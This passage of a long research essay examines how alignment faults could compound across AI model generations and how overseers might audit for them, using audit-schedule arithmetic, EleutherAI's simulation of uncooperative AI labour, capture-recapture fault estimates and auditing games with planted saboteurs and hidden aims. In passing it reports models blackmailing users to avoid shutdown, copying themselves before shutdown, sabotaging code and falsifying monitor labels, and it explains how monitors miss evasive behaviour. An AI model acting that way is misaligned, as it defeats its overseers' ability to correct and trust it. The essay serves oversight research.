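A regular rota needs fewer audits than random choice if nobody reacts to it. An audit followed by three unaudited generations multiplies the error by 0.5 × 1.2³, or 0.86, so the error shrinks over each cycle. With four unaudited generations the product is 1.04, and the error grows. Auditing each direction every fourth generation is therefore enough. This takes 10 audits per generation instead of the 15 needed with random choice, because a rota leaves no long gaps between audits.

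A regular audit schedule can fail if the error follows a cycle of its own. Suppose one error is multiplied by 1.2 each generation and another by −1.2, and the test measures only their sum. The second error changes sign every generation, so audits in every second generation always find it with the same sign and cannot distinguish it from the first. If the two errors cancel at each audit, they grow undetected. Audits in every third generation would distinguish them. A company that alternates major and minor releases and audits only the major ones could have a similar problem.

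Park and Sahai found that when readings are lost at random, rhythms like this one are what raise the critical rate above 1 − 1/α². They proved that taking measurements at slightly irregular times almost surely lowers the rate to that value. Their proof applies to systems that run continuously between measurements. Developers might get part of the benefit by sometimes auditing a model partway through training instead of only at release.

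Unlike the vehicles and machines in this research, developers anticipate measurements, and AI systems that help build their successors could as well. If everyone knows which tests are due, training effort may shift toward the tested qualities and away from the rest. Suppose this raises the multiplier of an unaudited direction from 1.2 to 1.4. Each of the 40 directions then needs an audit every third generation, or 13 to 14 audits per generation. If preparing for a known test instead makes its corrections shallower, so that c is 0.8, each direction needs an audit every second generation, or 20 audits per generation. If both happen, the company has to audit all 40 directions every generation.

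Surprise audits would then be the better choice, at 15 per generation. A compromise is to audit one generation, picked at random, in each block of four. The error still shrinks by 14% over every block, and nobody can be sure in advance which generation will be audited. But after that audit, everyone knows the rest of the block won't be checked, so the choice has to stay secret or some blocks need a second audit.

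### What someone would have to know

Applying any of these numbers to a real system requires g, the growth of each fault without correction. Nobody has measured it over several generations of a commercial model. The inheritance experiments by Askin and colleagues, in which students kept between 23% and 85% of their teachers' extra misalignment, suggest that some faults need no audits. The number of audits needed is very sensitive to g and also depends heavily on c.

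| Multiplier without correction | Audits out of 40 if correction halves the error | Audits out of 40 if correction removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 5 | 15 |
| 1.2 | 15 | 28 |
| 1.5 | 26 | 35 |

The table, which uses the mean-square rule, also shows how much even limited self-correction by AI systems could help. If each model removed an eighth of the error in a direction where it would otherwise grow by a factor of 1.2, that factor would fall to 1.05. The error would still grow, but the number of audits needed would drop from 15 to 5.

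The value of c must reflect real use as well as the test. For the repairs that held in chat but not in agentic work, the company would measure a small c, but the value in practice would be much larger. Audits also miss faults. Suppose an audit catches a growing fault only a third of the time, about the rate Anthropic estimated for its automated code review. Even auditing all 40 directions every generation would then catch each fault at that rate, which is above the threshold for typical error but below the one for mean-square error.

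This calculation also assumes that each miss is independent of the others and of the size of the error. Sinopoli and colleagues point out that real sensor networks can break such assumptions, for example when the people being tracked move near the edge of the area the sensors cover. If a model helps with the audits, a fault in its judgement could also break these assumptions, because a larger fault would be harder for it to find. Audits would then be least reliable when the error was largest, and the true threshold would be higher.

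The equations hold only near zero error. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reports a version of the data-rate theorem for holding a nonlinear system at a single point. It warns that keeping such a system within a region, or bringing it back from anywhere, is a fundamentally different problem from holding it at a point. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction*, a September 2026 paper on a simulated walking machine, uses the theorem only as motivation and notes that a machine can remain predictable while following the wrong path after a fault.

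Above all, the company needs a complete list of the directions in which error grows. If a forty-first is missing from the list, its p is zero, and no amount of auditing the other forty will bound its error unless correcting one of them reduces it. The calculations also treat p as fixed, although the share of directions that people can audit may change as AI systems do more of the work.

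## What happens if coverage shrinks as AI systems do more of the work?

Coverage may fall over time because AI systems produce more work than people can check, and because a system with hidden faults may help hide them. EleutherAI's simulation includes both effects, and in it the uncooperative share of AI labour settles at about 25%.

### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

The simulation splits the AI labour used to build more AI into a cooperative share, q_c, and an uncooperative share, q_u. Work is uncooperative if a mature later audit would flag it and it tends to give successor systems the same traits. Labour is counted by task, so if a model misbehaves in this way on 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour is uncooperative. Human labour stays constant, so its size relative to AI labour, q_h, shrinks as AI labour grows.

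New uncooperative work comes from three sources:

F_u = (1 − O_fix)(k_c q_c + k_h q_h + k_u q_u)

The first two terms are leakage, which is uncooperative behaviour that cooperative AI and people produce by accident, through oversights or poor understanding. The third is uncooperative labour copying itself. O_fix is the share of misbehaviour that developers have both found and fixed, and the same share comes off all three sources. The uncooperative share then moves toward its share of all new work, F:

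q_u′ = γ(F_u/F − q_u)

The constant γ sets how quickly new systems replace old ones. The prime means change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month, so faster AI progress produces the same path in less time.

Coverage depends on three stocks, each measured relative to the amount of AI labour. Known but unfixed problems are b, known and fixed problems are s, and e is the stock of ways to fail that escape the monitors. If people and AI are equally good at monitoring, the equations are

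b′ = c_m(q_c + q_h)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = c₀ + a c_m q_u/F − e

People and cooperative AI find problems at a rate set by c_m, and developers fix them at a rate ρ. The last term in each line represents dilution, because a fixed stock of monitoring covers less as automation expands. The stock of evasion grows because new automation brings new ways to fail (c₀) and because uncooperative labour works on avoiding detection, at which it is *a* times as productive as cooperative labour is at monitoring.

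Two fractions follow:

O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e)

O_fix = s/(b + s + e)

O_obs is what a company can see, but only O_fix reduces the uncooperative share. In the central case they start at 50% and 28%.

### Where the numbers come from

EleutherAI starts from an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5%, based on OpenAI's deception monitors and Google DeepMind's sabotage audits. If monitors catch half of all misbehaviour, the true rate is 5%. One half is a rough middle value, since monitors in experiments caught between 30% and 90% of agents hiding a side task, and organisations detect about 43% of breaches of their computer systems.

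The fix rate of 1.27 comes from the falling scores in Anthropic's model cards. Leakage hasn't been measured directly, so EleutherAI assumes that today's 5% is roughly steady and solves for the leakage that would keep it there, which is 0.062 for both people and AI. The remaining key values are mostly judgement. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour copies itself as well as cooperative labour does (k_u = 1) and is twice as good at evasion as cooperative labour is at monitoring (a = 2), but it has no strong reason to think that a isn't 10.

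### Why the share rises

At the start, human labour on building AI is five times AI labour. Most of the uncooperative work is leakage from people, and the uncooperative pool's copying of itself is a small part of the total. With the central values, about 5.1% of new work is uncooperative, so the 5% share barely changes. If human labour disappeared and nothing else changed, 8% of new work would be uncooperative, because human work would no longer dilute the pool's copying of itself, and the share would start to rise.

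If O_fix stayed at 28%, the uncooperative share would settle at about 16% in the model. But as the share grows, more labour goes into evasion and less into monitoring, so coverage shrinks. In the central case, the share settles at 25%, with O_obs down to about 34% and O_fix to about 19%. The decline of human labour therefore accounts for slightly more than half of the rise from 5% to 25%, and shrinking coverage accounts for the remainder.

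In the linear model, leakage steadily adds error along a direction whose multiplier is below 1. As the error grows, shrinking coverage raises that multiplier.

In the central case, the uncooperative share rises slowly. AI labour reaches parity with human labour after about a year, and the share crosses the 10% high-risk line roughly 1.4 years after that. It takes more than five years after parity to pass 20%. Nothing changes abruptly at parity, so the simulation has no single moment of handover that a company could prepare for and then move past.

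People would see some of this, because the observed rate, O_obs × q_u, rises from 2.5% to about 8.4% in the central case while the true share rises fivefold. EleutherAI also ran the simulation with values drawn randomly from wide ranges, and 35% of the runs ended below 10%. Among runs whose observed rate was no higher at parity than today, 60% ended below 10%, compared with 29% of the others. The same comparison when AI labour reached five times human labour gives 79% and 22%. The observed rate is therefore a useful warning, but a good record doesn't guarantee a safe path.

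### What keeps the share below 10%

| Change to the central case | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| A different starting share, human leakage rate or human skill at monitoring | About 25% |
| AI leakage at half the estimate | Under 10% |
| Uncooperative labour copies itself less than 70% as well as cooperative labour | Under 10% |
| Three times the monitoring effort | Under 10% |
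| Six times the fix rate | Just under 10% |
| An extremely high fix rate | About 8% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads to successors | About 1.5% |

Finding more problems helps more than fixing known ones faster, because developers can fix only what they have found. In the second row, people's leakage and monitoring affect only the early path, and their influence fades as AI labour grows. Better human work now would help in the long run only if it changed how the AI systems behave or how well they monitor one another.

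EleutherAI lists many limits. The most important is probably that the simulation treats all of today's misbehaviour as if it spread to successors. Most of it does not, but the assumption stands in for an expectation that more of it will, and the last row of the table shows how much the result depends on this. The simulation also holds leakage constant, although alignment might become harder as systems improve. It assumes that suppression never hits cooperative work by mistake, so it can't show the downsides of heavy oversight. It leaves out any response by companies or governments to bad news, and it is less reliable once the uncooperative share is large enough for open resistance. Some of these limits push the result up and others push it down. Random variation in leakage and copying makes the outlook worse. With moderate variation, 25–29% of runs stay below 10%, depending on how extreme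 the swings can be.

### What a single share leaves out

The simulation has one number for misbehaviour and one for the fraction that monitors see. A fraction of 50% could mean that monitors catch every kind of misbehaviour half the time, or that they always catch half the kinds and never catch the others, and the simulation does not distinguish between these cases.

Uneven coverage eventually leads to a much larger uncooperative share than even coverage with the same average. Suppose human labour has become negligible and coverage no longer changes. If monitors catch every kind of uncooperative labour half the time, the uncooperative share settles at the 16% calculated above. If they miss half the kinds completely, developers still fix a good part of the other half, which stays small. But nothing removes the kinds that monitors miss. These copy themselves as well as cooperative labour does,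 and leakage keeps adding to them, so their share grows until hardly any cooperative labour is left. It takes well over ten doublings of AI labour for their share to reach half.

A single share also can't show one fault contributing to another, or distinguish harmless uncooperative habits from dangerous ones. EleutherAI suggests splitting each pool into five by how strongly its behaviour spreads to successors. The behaviour that spreads most strongly would then come to dominate the uncooperative pool, and the pool's average rate of copying would rise over time, much as the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate in the linear model. The split would add many parameters that nobody can yet estimate, so it is reasonable to start with one share. Because the split would sort behaviour by how well it spreads, a company would still need to know which kinds its monitors miss.

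### When checking costs too much

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the source of the earlier model in which human verification restores alignment and drift erodes it, explains drift through the cost of checking. Tasks run from 0 to 1 in order of how hard they are to automate. The cost of automating task i is i/K, where K is the effective scale of computing. The cost of verifying it is

c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S

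where w is an expert's wage, t(i) is how long an error takes to show, and S is the expert's experience. Companies automate a task when doing so costs less than the wage, and they can afford to verify it when c_H is below a budget B. The measurability gap Δm is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

Alignment τ, a proportion between 0 and 1, changes at the rate

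τ′ = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

where T is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, and η is how strongly the gap causes drift. When the gap is zero or negative, there is no drift. Alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm). Suppose, for example, that T is 0.2 and η is 0.5. Alignment settles at 0.8 with a gap of 0.1, but at 0.5 with a gap of 0.4. To hold it at 0.8 with the larger gap, people would have to spend 80% of their time on oversight, and with a gap above 0.5 there would not be enough human time to do it.

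Coverage can also shrink in absolute terms. Experts gain experience by doing measurable work or practising on simulations, and they lose it at a steady rate. As AI agents take over the measurable work, experts' experience falls unless simulated practice replaces it. Some errors take a long time to appear, and if experience halves, so does the longest delay at which the company can still afford to check the work. For example, a team that could vouch for work whose errors appear within two years could then vouch only for work whose errors appear within one.

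Companies could close the gap by having AI check AI. The paper argues that this would produce false confidence because similar systems share blind spots, and its model represents this as a penalty that multiplies the drift. In the example above, if AI checkers cut the measured gap from 0.4 to 0.1 but shared blind spots made drift ten times stronger, alignment would fall from 0.5 to 0.29. The checkers would help in this example if the penalty were below four. The paper assumes that the penalty is much greater than 1 but doesn't estimate it, and the rest of the model isn't calibrated to data either.

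Like average fidelity, the gap compares totals. If agents can do the easier half of all tasks and people can check only the harder half, the gap is zero and the equation predicts no drift, even though nobody checks anything the agents do. According to the paper, the real danger lies in tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The gap matches the size of that group only when agents can do nearly everything.

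### When tests reward the wrong beliefs

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* describes how tests can reward the deception they were meant to catch. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each with a test signal and a true value. A belief is deceptive if it raises the test score but has negative true value. Models with higher test scores leave more descendants, and true value has no direct effect on reproduction.

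The result depends mostly on the correlation r between signal and value. Before selection, the expected deceptive share is 1/4 − arcsin(r)/2π, which is 25% when r is 0 and about 10% when r is 0.8. Selection raised the share to about 35% when r was 0, and no deceptive beliefs remained when r was 1. In a version with separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs, the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the starting pool, and about 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection did not cause all of that rise, because some beliefs in the neutral cluster also had a positive signal and a negative value, which makes them deceptive.

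The paper defines coverage as the share of beliefs that a test can activate. Test scores did not change significantly in a version with different coverage. This is less surprising given that a test that activates a deceptive belief gives the model credit for it. Activating a belief helps only if the test can distinguish good behaviour from bad.

In the simulation, updating the tests to target common deceptive beliefs lowered true value when done on its own. Improving the evaluators' judgement lowered the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points but also lowered test scores, which a company might resist. Combining better judgement, changing tests and random variation between generations lowered the deceptive share by about 9 points, raised true value and left scores unchanged. The paper did not test these changes in pairs, so its results can't show whether all three are necessary. The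 simulation also adds up the effects of beliefs as if they were independent, which leaves out most of the coupling that the fine-tuning experiments found.

### An index made of four signals

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure drift directly while an AI system improved its own work. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. The model revised each answer for up to 20 cycles, using feedback on the previous version. It improved its answers through new prompts, which is a much milder process than training a successor.

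Their Goal Drift Index compares each answer with the model's first one:

GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × structure + 0.29 × distribution

Each signal measures a distance between answers. The meaning signal compares numerical representations of the two answers, the vocabulary signal compares word frequencies, the structure signal compares features such as length and lists, and the distribution signal compares recent answers as a group with the original ones. The researchers learned the weights from a small set of answers that people labelled for drift, and they stop the process if the index passes 0.44.

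Scores rose by 18.3% on code and 16.8% on mathematics, but by only 3.8% on truthfulness, while the average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35. The experiment had no comparison run without the safeguards, so it can't show that they kept drift low. The paper's claims about stability are also hard to rely on, because it reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged and in another that 91.5% did.

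The index can stay low when an answer becomes false and rise when only the wording and format change. Suppose an answer changes "the tests failed" to "the tests passed" and nothing else. Its distances might be 0.05 for meaning, vocabulary and distribution and 0 for structure, giving an index of about 0.04. If the model instead rewrites an honest paragraph as a list in different words, the distances might be 0.2 for meaning, 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.9 for structure and 0.3 for distribution. The index is then 0.45, which is high enough to stop the process. These distances are invented, but in the experiment, separate checks on the truthfulness tasks found 91 fabrications even though the average index there was well below the threshold.

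Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first model is already misaligned, the index measures distance from the wrong starting point, and that a system built to evade the index might succeed. They argue that drift can stay bounded using the earlier reasoning about a steady push and a multiplier below 1, which applies only to drift that the four signals register. Because the set of signals is fixed, it can cover less of the drift if later systems go wrong in ways that leave meaning, wording and format almost unchanged.

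### Which observations would tell the models apart

| Model | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Observed misbehaviour bends upward as AI does more of the work, then levels off | Misbehaviour stays flat after AI labour passes human labour, with no extra effort on oversight |
| *Some Simple Economics of AGI* | Alignment falls as the gap between what agents can do and what people can check widens | Alignment holds as the gap widens, with no more human checking |
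| *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* | Wider tests help little unless scores also track true value better | Wider tests alone reduce harm in real use |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Drift settles early while quality keeps improving | Serious faults keep accumulating while the index is low |

Some evidence bears on the third row. Chen and colleagues' agents found repairs that carried over much better when the agents used several tests of a fault. Wider testing can therefore help a good deal, though those tests were probably much better matched to the faults than the simulated tests were.

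The first two models are harder to tell apart, because both predict trouble as AI does more of the work. If a company kept its catch rate constant and human checking kept pace with what agents can do, alignment would hold steady in the economic model. In EleutherAI's equations, the uncooperative share would still rise to about 16%, because uncooperative labour copies itself. Evidence that faults pass from one generation to the next would therefore favour EleutherAI's model. A fault rate that follows the delay before errors show, rather than the amount of AI labour, would favour the economic one. Either comparison needs an estimate of the true catch rate, which a company can get only afterwards, by re-testing frozen models with better audits until the scores stop rising.

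Sudden and gradual failures would also look different to monitors. EleutherAI compared its simulation with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one model generation suddenly becomes almost entirely uncooperative. A jump like that produces a hump in observed misbehaviour even when monitors catch little, because uncooperative systems must work for a while before they can build new ways to hide. EleutherAI also modelled a gradual path to the same outcome, in which nearly 40% of AI labour is already uncooperative today and monitors see about 7% of it. The observed rate on this path is the same 2.5% today and rises with no obvious hump. EleutherAI considers coverage that low implausible, but the observed rate alone can't rule it out.

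## How can overseers detect and limit error they do not yet measure?

A single observed rate of misbehaviour can't show how much the monitors miss. Overseers can estimate this from two separate searches of the same model, because the overlap between their findings shows how thorough each search was. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

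### Counting faults that nobody has found

Suppose one team of auditors finds 30 kinds of failure in a model, another finds 24, and 18 kinds appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%. If it is equally good at finding the kinds that the first team missed, its 24 are 60% of all the kinds, so there are 40. Between them the teams know 36 (30 + 24 − 18), which leaves about four that nobody has found. The general formula is

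N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' totals and m is the number they share. If these were the 40 growing faults in the earlier audit example, the company's audits would never reach four of them.

The formula works only if the two searches are independent, and they seldom are. If neither team can detect a further 20 kinds of fault, the estimate is still 40 when the true number is 60. Faults that are hard to find also make the estimate too low. Suppose a model has 20 obvious faults, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 40 subtle ones, each of which a team finds 15% of the time. Each team finds about 24 and they share about 17, so they estimate 34 in all. Together they have found 31, so they might think they had nearly finished when almost half the faults were still unknown. The estimate can also be too high if the teams share few findings because one tests only coding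 and the other only conversation.

AI auditors probably share blind spots. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that existing AI auditors either refuse to play a user who wants to cause a catastrophe or fail to get the model under audit to do harmful work, which makes models look safer than they are. Two companies using such auditors would miss the same faults. Anthropic and OpenAI assessed each other's models in 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. Because both companies also audit their own models, such exchanges probably come closer to two independent searches for faults.

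With many audits, a formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the number of kinds of error not yet found as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of kinds found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. If ten audits find 12 kinds once and 9 kinds twice, the estimate is eight. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to a search through changes to a model's prompt, warns that the estimate errs low and covers only what that search method could find.

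Capture-recapture requires at least one extra audit, and someone has to decide which findings count as the same kind. Grouping findings more broadly raises the overlap between audits and lowers the estimate. The estimate also doesn't show where the missing faults are.

### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

An auditing game compares its result with the truth, which capture-recapture never does. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the flaw was a secret aim of exploiting the systems that score models during training, and four human teams looked for it.

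People can play a given game only once, so Anthropic built AI agents that can play it repeatedly. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent tended to stick with its first hypothesis, and that pooling the findings of many agents helped. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 versions of an open-weight model. Each version had one of 14 flaws, from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained further not to admit it. The agent could make ten guesses at the flaw.

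In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, mixed them with two harmless ones, and gave a researcher two hours with the audit's results.

| Source | What researchers planted | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 game | One secret aim | Four human teams | Three teams found it |
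| Anthropic's agents | The same aim | One agent | Found in 13% of runs |
| Anthropic's agents | The same aim | Many agents, findings pooled | Found in 42% of runs |
| Anthropic's agents | Ten behaviours | An agent holding many conversations in parallel | Seven found |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 flaws across 56 models | An agent that could only chat | Found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | The same flaws | The agent with its best tool | Found in 58.0% of runs |
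| Treutlein and colleagues | Three saboteurs, two harmless models | A person with an automated auditor | All five identified |
| Treutlein and colleagues | The same five models | The automated auditor alone | One saboteur flagged |

An agent with an overall detection rate of 35.5% can catch some flaws in nearly every run and miss others in most. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries from Petri, the auditing toolkit behind Anthropic's model-card scores, its overall rate fell to 30.9%, but it found different flaws. In 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, it caught a model that withheld information to protect animals, compared with 37 runs with Petri. It caught a model that deferred to users who were wrong in 17 runs with chat alone and 41 with Petri. Running both audits would cover more flaws than repeating either one.

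One planted flaw resembles the slanted research adviser. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely found this flaw by chatting with the model, and tools that read the model's internal activity didn't help. In models with the weaker training against confession, the agent found the flaw in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it used a tool that made the model write the user's side of conversations. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because its training examples included such users. A bias that arose without a special set of examples might leave no such clue.

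Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's internal activity. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave models random web text before and after fine-tuning and compared their internal activity. The differences often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. An agent that could see these traces was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as one that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. The researchers suspect the traces come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, which ordinary training does not provide.

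Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, came closest to testing an inherited flaw. They planted harmless quirks in models, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, and matched how often each model showed its quirk. They then trained new models from a different family on examples written by the models with quirks. An AI tool that describes another model's internal activity identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it from another model. The models were small and the quirks trivial, so the size of the gap may not carry over. The result still suggests that the usual auditing games overstate how well auditors would find faults that models inherit from earlier models.

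A planted flaw can be easier or harder to find in a more realistic model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' race, sex and age in medical models. Models that had kept more of their medical accuracy showed more traces of the race bias, while those that had kept more of their ability to chat showed fewer traces of the sex bias. The rate at which auditors find planted flaws is therefore a rough guide to how well they would find real ones, and it covers only flaws that somebody thought of planting. Each auditing game also takes the time of people who could be auditing real models.

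### Tests kept out of training

Using a test to choose between finished models makes its scores less reliable, just as training against it does. Suppose 20 versions of a model are equally honest and a test measures honesty with a typical error of 2 points. The version with the best score will look about 3.7 points better than it is. A held-out test, which plays no part in training or in choosing between versions, does not have this bias.

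Anthropic admitted that it had developed and tested its auditing agents on the same 2025 game, so the results may be unrepresentative. In their work on automated repairs, Chen and colleagues had an AI auditor invent a new scenario for each fault instead of reusing a known template. The training methods could not have been fitted to those exact scenarios in advance, but the same Claude model invented the scenarios and judged the results. Tests from outside evaluators such as UK AISI are held out almost automatically, as long as the company hasn't seen them. The company may learn from the results, so the next round needs new tests.

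Overseers can also use held-out tests to estimate the multiplier of unobserved directions. If a company measures a few kinds of fault but deliberately leaves them out of training for a generation, their growth suggests what is happening to untested faults. The company must leave known faults uncorrected for that time, which may be unacceptable if they are dangerous. The comparison also fails if the untested faults behave differently from the measured ones, or if the model recognises the tests.

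### Old models as a record

When a new test reveals a fault, developers can find out whether it is growing by running the test on earlier models, if those still exist. Suppose a company tests its last five models on 10,000 cases each, and the fault appears in 100 cases for the oldest and 207 for the newest. The fault has grown by about 20% a generation, and the total rise is far more than chance would likely produce. A rise from 100 to 120 between two neighbouring models is the same rate of growth, but it could easily be chance. Keeping more old models therefore makes slow growth much easier to detect, and developers don't have to foresee the fault when they save them.

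In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights (the learned parameters) of every model it releases or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that retiring models restricts research on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

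An occasional re-audit of an old model requires storing its weights, which is cheap, but not keeping it available to the public, which is expensive because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Auditors would also need the instructions and software that surrounded the old model, since these affect how it behaves. A promise like Anthropic's might not cover a model that a company trained and then shelved.

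*On model weight preservation* gives an argument for deleting the weights of a model that turns out to have dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the weights, or the model might copy them out itself. The case for deletion is therefore strongest when the model's faults would be most important to study.

### Searching without a list

Automated audits widen coverage by searching for misbehaviour without a fixed set of questions. In Petri, an AI auditor receives a short instruction, invents a scenario, plays the user and simulates any software the tested model uses. An AI judge then scores the transcript. Treutlein and colleagues used about 700 instructions to produce about 2,100 transcripts per audit, far more than a person could write by hand.

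New scenarios turn up new faults. In 2025 researchers reported that models from several companies would, in experiments, blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more failures, in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels for AI monitoring and coached whistleblowers. False labels are a particular concern if developers use them to train the next monitor in a chain of AI systems.

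The search still depends on its starting instructions. Sheshadri and colleagues note that Petri's default instructions concentrate on high-stakes sabotage, which probably explains why it missed some flaws. A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to its disposition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which a model could copy itself elsewhere before a shutdown. Several models scored zero because they hadn't noticed that the shutdown would interrupt their work. A successor with the same disposition that noticed more might score much worse.

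The main burden is reading transcripts. In Treutlein and colleagues' test, the automated auditor usually flagged the saboteurs' bad transcripts correctly, but for two of the three models, averaging over thousands of conversations hid that evidence. The researcher caught them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs did not try to hide, so the result is little evidence about models that would.

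### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Overseers can also find faults that nobody listed by checking what has changed since the last model. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next word. Small shifts can reveal a changed behaviour even on unrelated text, and the method found hidden objectives in cases where an earlier one had failed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) matches internal features between models with different designs, and presents the result as a first step that other methods must confirm. Examining a model's internals may not always be necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model that only described differences between two models' answers did about as well as a method based on internal features.

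Comparing models usually works better than studying one alone, as Szablewski and colleagues confirmed, but it cannot reveal a fault that passes unchanged from one model to the next. In the ten-direction example, one generation reduces each overseen error by 0.5 and increases the unobserved one by only 0.01, so the dangerous change is a fiftieth the size of each welcome one. Comparing generation 10 with a preserved copy of generation 0 improves the odds of finding the unobserved error, which has by then grown by 0.26 while each overseen error has fallen by about 1. Overseers must still separate a few unintended changes from many intended ones.

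### Slowing growth in directions nobody watches

Finding a fault allows developers to correct it. Other methods aim to lower the multiplier of faults that stay hidden.

The simplest way to limit unmeasured error is to optimize less. Suppose a trusted model shows some unnoticed harmful behaviour once in 100,000 answers. A developer ranks its answers by score and picks at random from the best tenth. Even if every harmful answer lands in that tenth, the harmful share rises only tenfold, to one in 10,000. If the developer instead picks the single best of a million answers, there is no useful limit. The tenfold limit also applies to good behaviour, so a brilliant solution that the trusted model finds once in a million attempts will appear at most once in 100,000. A company racing its competitors may not accept that restriction.

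The guarantee also weakens if each generation's trusted model is its predecessor. The limit loosens tenfold each time, and after five generations it allows the behaviour in every answer, so the trusted model has to stay the same throughout.

Keeping a new model's weights close to an earlier model's raises the same problem. Suppose development multiplies an unobserved error by 1.2, and developers then move the new model's weights 20% of the way back toward those of a reference model. If errors mix in the same proportion, using the predecessor as the reference multiplies the error by 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2, or 1.16, each generation, so it keeps growing. With a fixed reference, the inherited error is multiplied by 0.96 each generation, and the total settles at five times the reference's own error.

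Mixing a model's weights with the original's may not shrink an error in proportion. When Wang, Bau and Wallace moved a model with a planted age bias 20% of the way back toward the original, the bias was as strong as before. It fell below their threshold only at 40% or more. Side effects of the training did recover. Over the range of mixtures, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to 0.97, where 1 matches the original model. Mixing may therefore protect neglected qualities from Goodhart pressure better than it removes a fault that training rewarded. Mixing also can't be used when a company trains a successor from scratch, because the two sets of weights don't correspond. And if the reference model has the fault, staying close to it preserves the fault, much as the consistency training that Africa and Mani studied often strengthened sycophancy.

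Training on stated principles aims to reduce many unmeasured errors along with the measured ones. A model that learns why it should report unwelcome results might stop making false test claims and also give fairer advice on questions that no test covers. Some evidence supports this idea. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, synthetic stories of well-behaved AI helped on questions that no story addressed. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that teaching models the content of their specification, the document that sets out how they should behave, improved how they generalized from later alignment training. Developers could measure the benefit by leaving several kinds of fault out of the training examples and checking whether training on principles reduces those faults too.

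The principles people write for models may conflict. In October 2025 Anthropic described a study that used over 300,000 queries to test several companies' model specifications and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguous passages. Where a specification is unclear, the model's existing dispositions, including any bias, probably determine how it interprets the text.
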